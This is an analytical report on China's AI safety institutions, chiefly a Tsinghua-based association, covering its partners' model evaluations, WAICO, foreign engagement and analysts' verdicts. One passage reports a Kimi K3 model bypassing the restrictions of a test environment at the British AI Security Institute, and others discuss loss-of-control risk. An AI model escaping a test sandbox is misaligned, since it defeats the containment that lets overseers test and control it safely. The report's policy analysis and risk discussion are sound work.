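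These results depend on where the testers set the thresholds, and the laboratory was not fully independent because it builds models itself. But its methods were close to those used abroad. AI Frontiers noted that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw Chinese evaluations converging with American and British ones. Shared software makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test, even without a formal agreement between their countries.

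The 2025 results are now out of date because the models have changed so much. Concordia AI has since built its own platform to monitor frontier risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform is separate from the laboratory's study, so its scores do not show how the original 18 models would do today, but they make it unsafe to assume that newer models would also stay out of the red zone.

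The laboratory has continued to develop its own tests. At WAIC 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a system that combines tests of a model's capability, safety and tool use throughout the model's development. In a publication by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo considered the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier AI in China. But he found little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

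### CAICT's evaluations and its view of loss of control

CAICT's testing is closer to industry. In late 2025 it evaluated AI models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The finding is useful because it concerns a specific weakness that developers can fix. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the first batch of its new safety assessments, as Ding reported in *ChinAI #351*. If registration is voluntary, companies that expect poor results can decline to register.

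CAICT also published a long report on AI safety in November 2025. The report acknowledged that artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, might escape human control. But it ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because such a loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

There is a reasonable case for this ranking, since regulators have limited time and fraud and cyberattacks hurt people now. But the attention a risk deserves also depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of causing one unit of harm and another has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.5 units from the first and 10 from the second, or 20 times as much. How soon a risk might arise also matters less if the safeguards take years to develop, since work on them has to start before the danger is close.

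The ranking already looks out of date, since Yao included loss of control among his three major risks at the association's workshop, and Xi Jinping had raised it in his opening speech at WAIC the day before. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the speech Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She was not sure he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. It is unclear whether CAICT has revised its view since November 2025.

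CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory now share influence over standards. In 2026 Zhou became chair of a national group on AI safety standards, with CAICT's Wei Kai among the vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The other vice-chairs include an expert from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results, which was also a topic at the association's workshop in July. Zhou and Wei are both on the association's list of experts, so the association may influence standards through them, but it does not hold the group's authority.

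### Still outside the network of institutes

The association has not joined the international network of AI safety institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

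UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members that founded the network in 2024, and China is still not among them. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, the month of the association's workshop, and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance, which is much like what Yao was asking for in Shanghai, covers how outside evaluators can choose tests, get a model to perform at its full ability and make results comparable.

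There is no public evidence that the association has tested a model jointly with the network or any of its members. Foreign delegates attended its workshop, but attending a discussion is much easier than giving another country's researchers access to a model or to sensitive test questions. American policy is another obstacle. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI, a founding member of the association, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. AI Frontiers noted that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it.

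### No visible role in the US-China dialogue

The association does not appear in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a review of Chinese opinion on the new AI dialogue between Beijing and Washington, although people close to the association do. The two governments agreed to start the dialogue during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

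At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre that later co-hosted the workshop, thought a broad agreement was unrealistic. She proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, shared terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The association's members could help with the first two.

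The talks have gone through government channels. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first took place in September, during the two countries' regular trade consultations. The governments planned another round for November, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). None of these announcements mentions a role for the association. Its members may be advising Chinese negotiators in private, but that would not be an act of the association.

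### Has WAICO replaced it?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has attracted far more official attention than the association. Premier Li Qiang proposed such a body at WAIC in July 2025. That September, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that WAICO would replace the association as China's main body for AI safety governance. It expected the internet regulator to manage AI at home and WAICO to represent China and its allies abroad.

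On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, which began to test whether the association would continue alongside it. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The association held its workshop two days later and said there that it would keep representing China in exchanges with safety institutes, so WAICO's founding did not end the association or its stated purpose.

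The two bodies also do different jobs. WAICO is an organisation of states. Its founding agreement mentions safety, but Alvin Wang Graylin described it mainly as a way to provide infrastructure and training to developing countries, and noted that no major Western democracy had signed (Graylin and colleagues). Britain and the United States have two of the most important AI safety institutes, so WAICO is currently a poor place to meet those institutes.

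Geopolitechs was more accurate if "main vehicle" means the body that China's leaders promote most. Xi presented WAICO as a milestone in his speech at the conference, and in November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then but was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It could still take over the association's work by setting up its own safety evaluations or attracting countries with established institutes.

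## Do analysts think the association has substance?

Analysts mostly agree that the association brings together serious people but has very little of its own. They disagree about how much that matters, partly because they have talked to different people.

### Who the analysts are

Singer and colleagues are still the main source. They used interviews and documents to reconstruct how the association came about, but they published in June 2025, when it was four months old. Later writers rely on their study. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a favourable paper from MIRI, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme AI risks, cites that study and the association's own "About Us" page, so it adds little independent evidence.

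Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, follows Chinese safety policy closely and sends staff to many of the events it reports. It is not a detached observer. It co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus alongside Yao, Xue and Fu. At WAIC 2025 it ran a workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua institutes. The two best-informed sources, Concordia AI and Carnegie, therefore work with each other and with Tsinghua, which houses the association. Both have reasons to want Chinese safety work to succeed, although Concordia AI has criticised the association's members.

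The other analysts saw less of the association. DigiChina wrote five days before the launch and relied on the website and public listings. The newsletter Geopolitechs draws on its author's attendance at side events in Paris and conversations with Chinese participants. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo went to WAIC 2026 for the Asia Society and report many conversations with unnamed people. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote about China's national debate, not the association, and drew heavily on Chen Yixin's published essay.

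Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the Chinese debate is quiet because of control rather than consent. If so, we can infer almost nothing from the lack of open criticism of the association inside China.

### Does it matter that the association supervises nobody?

The most common complaint is that the association talks to foreigners and leaves Chinese developers alone. Singer and colleagues accept the description but think a single point of contact is still worth having. Without one, a foreign institute would have to work out which of several rival Chinese bodies to approach.

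They also expect ideas from abroad to spread into Chinese practice through the association's members, without a treaty. Their main example is companies' safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to define levels of risk that would trigger safety measures. Seven months later, CAICT's industry alliance released a Chinese set of commitments.

The example shows that ideas spread, but it is weak evidence that the association has substance, because the association launched two months after the alliance published. Concordia AI noted that the alliance put less emphasis than the Seoul commitments on thresholds for critical risks. Those thresholds are the part of the commitments most likely to stop a company from releasing a model.

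Western ideas also reach Chinese readers through ordinary journalism. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* analysed more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays. The Chinese summaries were urgent and credible, though they often left out the party's control and competition with the United States. An association that only passed on such ideas would add little. To add more, it would have to get a regulator or a laboratory to act on them.

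Singer and colleagues thought this might happen if an AI accident embarrassed the leadership. Such an accident would probably involve a Chinese model, because China's internet controls keep many foreign AI services away from ordinary users. Attention could then shift quickly from innovation to risk. In August 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This happened in a test, not an accident, but it is awkward for the association that its British counterpart ran the test.

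### Can the members' capacity make up for its own?

After the Paris launch, the newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that the association was "not even a concrete organization" but a loose network without a secretariat, authority or resources. The newsletter took this as a sign that Chinese institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government either had not decided on its approach or preferred things as they were.

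Singer and colleagues saw the same arrangement as an advantage for the state, which did not have to favor one institution over the others. Both readings can be right, because not choosing keeps every institution involved but also leaves nobody in charge.

Triolo gave the fullest defence of the network model in 2026, in his contribution to the report by Graylin and colleagues. He suggested that foreigners had been asking the wrong question when they kept asking where China's AI safety institute was. China also spreads responsibility across overlapping institutions in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. He saw a division of labour in AI safety, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua's governance institute and Zeng Yi's Beijing institute work out which risks to test for and why.

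He also thought a laboratory that trains large models has an advantage in evaluating them. Testers who only send questions to a finished model cannot examine its internal activity or the versions saved earlier in training. Engineers who have built such models know what to ask for and how a test can go wrong, for example because a model's training data included the answers.

This is a good argument that China has more capacity than a search for one institute would find, but a much weaker argument for the association. Neither Zeng's institute nor TC260, the committee behind China's AI safety governance framework, is a member. The Shanghai laboratory wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, which is also not a member. The association would deserve credit if it had got its members to do something they would not have done separately, such as agreeing on one set of danger thresholds. The closest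 example is the 2025 company commitments, which were mostly CAICT's earlier work.

Triolo acknowledged another problem with relying on members. The Shanghai laboratory might have to evaluate its own competitors, and Alibaba or DeepSeek would have an obvious reason not to show it an unreleased model. A neutral secretariat could help, but no analyst has found one.

### Does Beijing only want a seat at the table?

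DigiChina took the association's creation as evidence that China still wanted to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Singer and colleagues broadly agreed, and called the association a "passport" to important conversations. If Beijing supported the association only to gain this access, its support would be weak evidence that it takes the risks seriously.

One counterargument is that China's leaders were already worried about AI. Ding Xuexiang gave his "gray rhino" warning three weeks before the launch, and Concordia AI pointed out that top officials rarely use the label. When they had used it about finance, concrete government action tended to accompany it.

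On 28 February 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public safety that grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. A national emergency plan released the same week listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

In April the Politburo held its second study session devoted to AI. According to the official readout, the leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought such statements made the association's mission more credible and might lead to regulation.

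The emergency plan is especially good evidence because it was written mainly for a domestic audience. A government that only wanted to impress other countries would have had little reason to list AI alongside animal epidemics in such a plan.

But the leaders' concern is hard to trace to the association. The expert who briefed the Politburo in April was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member. At WAIC three months later, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The idea had also reached officials before Paris. According to The Straits Times, the first version of the governance framework, published under the internet regulator's guidance in September 2024, described future AI that might replicate itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control.

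China's leaders could both want a seat in international AI discussions and fear the technology. But if they saw the association as an important way to reduce the danger, they would probably have given it some money or powers, and there is no public sign that they have.

### Does "safety" mean information control?

Alex Colville makes a harsher criticism in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which argues that foreigners misunderstand what Chinese institutions mean by AI safety. Colville names Scott Singer, Matt Sheehan and Jack Clark among those who see too much common ground.

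Colville's evidence is a set of standards that the CAC, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require developers to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments helped draft the standards.

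Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered only statements about the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added praise for official ones. All three companies had signed the commitments or helped draft the standards.

Even sympathetic sources support part of this. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the final versions of China's first national AI security standards still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A year later, people close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice meant security and information control. Graylin found that leading laboratories treated safety as a compliance issue and paid little attention to loss of control.

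Some of the people Graylin spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left laboratories with too little computing power for testing. This is only a partial explanation, because a laboratory that is short of computing power still chooses what to cut.

On the other side, CAICT's head warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse at the association's plenary, four days before Colville's article appeared. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the governance framework's second edition, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The guests on Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) said the safety community's concerns had moved from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control.

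Triolo's optimism and Graylin's pessimism, which appeared in the same Asia Society report, conflict less than they seem to. Graylin was describing laboratories and regulators, while Triolo was describing research and evaluation institutions, several of which belong to the association. Colville's criticism therefore applies strongly to the rules companies have to follow, but less to the association's own members.

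The rules still matter more to what companies release. A model could pass every test question about national unity and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. However, Colville also notes that developers must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before legally launching it. The United States has no such requirement, and China's leaders could choose to add tests for dangerous capabilities to the political ones.

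### What did Xi mean by loss of control?

Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026 is the best evidence that the association might have substance. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reported that it was his first in-person appearance at the conference. Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and explicitly mentioned loss of control. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

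The specialists DigiChina asked about the speech were less sure. Rebecca Arcesati pointed out that "control" has meant several things in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad meaning that included preserving human judgement and power. On that reading, people could lose control by handing too many decisions to machines that worked as intended. Arcesati did find one hint of a more technical worry. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and the inherent ones might include flaws in how models are designed.

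Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, was more confident about the same distinction and thought it overlapped with the Western one between AI systems that escape control and people who misuse them.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, paid more attention to the prominence Xi gave safety, which used to appear near the bottom of leaders' speeches, if at all. Lu attributed this to Chinese models having nearly caught up. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant. Now China has to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

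Xi had called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought this would most likely lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. Schaefer also thought Xi was not ready to give up open-source AI.

Schaefer's reading is the most useful because events can prove it wrong, but there is some reason to be cautious about it. The monitoring and emergency systems that Xi called for closely resemble those in the Politburo readout of April 2025. Repeating the request 15 months later may mean the leadership wanted to expand these systems, but it may also mean officials had not built much.

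### What limits foreign engagement?

Much of the association's value depends on whether foreigners will work with it, and American policy makes this difficult. One of its members, BAAI, is on the US government's Entity List, which bars transfers of technology to it. The list is generally for organisations with ties to foreign military activity.

Americans may still talk to BAAI, but AI Frontiers noted that the boundary of what is allowed is unclear on a technical subject like AI. Explaining at a workshop how to get a model to reveal a dangerous ability, for example, might count as a safety discussion or as a transfer of know-how, so a cautious lawyer would advise an American researcher not to go. The listing covers only one member, but a meeting of the whole network could raise the same problem for everyone who attends.

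Singer and colleagues reported that US policymakers feared technical cooperation would inadvertently improve capabilities with military uses. The fear has some basis, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains information about making weapons.

Other countries are freer to work with Chinese organisations. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations before the association existed, and Britain and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025.

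There is distrust on the Chinese side too. Chinese delegates in Paris told Geopolitechs that they saw the network of AI safety institutes as a Western attempt to set the rules for testing without China. At WAIC 2026, Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Their most common request was for the United States to remove Chinese firms from its restriction lists. Several volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

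Graylin expected proposals about hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons to make more progress than proposals about loss of control. That may be slightly less true since Xi's speech, because Chinese officials can now cite their leader on loss of control. Misuse is still the easier topic to start with, because discussing it doesn't require either government to accept that its own companies' models might be uncontrollable.

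### Which of the 2025 judgements held up?

| Judgement in 2025 | Made by | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The association was unlikely to test models in the short term | Geopolitechs | Correct |
| Regulation of advanced AI might follow the Politburo's warnings | Singer and colleagues | Partly correct: guidelines for AI agents, but no general AI law |
| The association might help China join the network of institutes, though opposition would persist | DigiChina | China is still outside |
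| Exclusion might push China to build its own governance system | Chinese experts, reported by Geopolitechs | Partly correct: China founded WAICO, which deals mainly with development |
| Chinese and Western ideas of safety were not really converging | China Media Project | Correct about much regulation, less so about leaders' language and members' tests |

The guidelines for AI agents are the clearest sign of action. The internet regulator issued them jointly with other bodies in May 2026, and they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under these rules, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines came two months before Xi's speech, so the speech cannot have caused them, and there is no public evidence that the association did.

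Singer and colleagues had proposed judging the association's early influence at home by how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was weak. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of 2024. It counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. The new company commitments were voluntary.

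Later reports gave reason not to give up on Chinese AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and that a new version of Z.AI's GLM model was being released in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. Graylin's description of laboratories that only comply with rules may therefore already be too simple, although a company can also create a safety department because it expects new rules.

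The sceptics' view of the association has held up better than their view of China. Since 2025, the most important steps have come from Xi, the internet regulator, TC260 and individual companies rather than the association. In October 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) still called for direct channels for Chinese and American companies and researchers to share safety information. The association's founding initiative had asked for much the same thing in Paris 20 months earlier.
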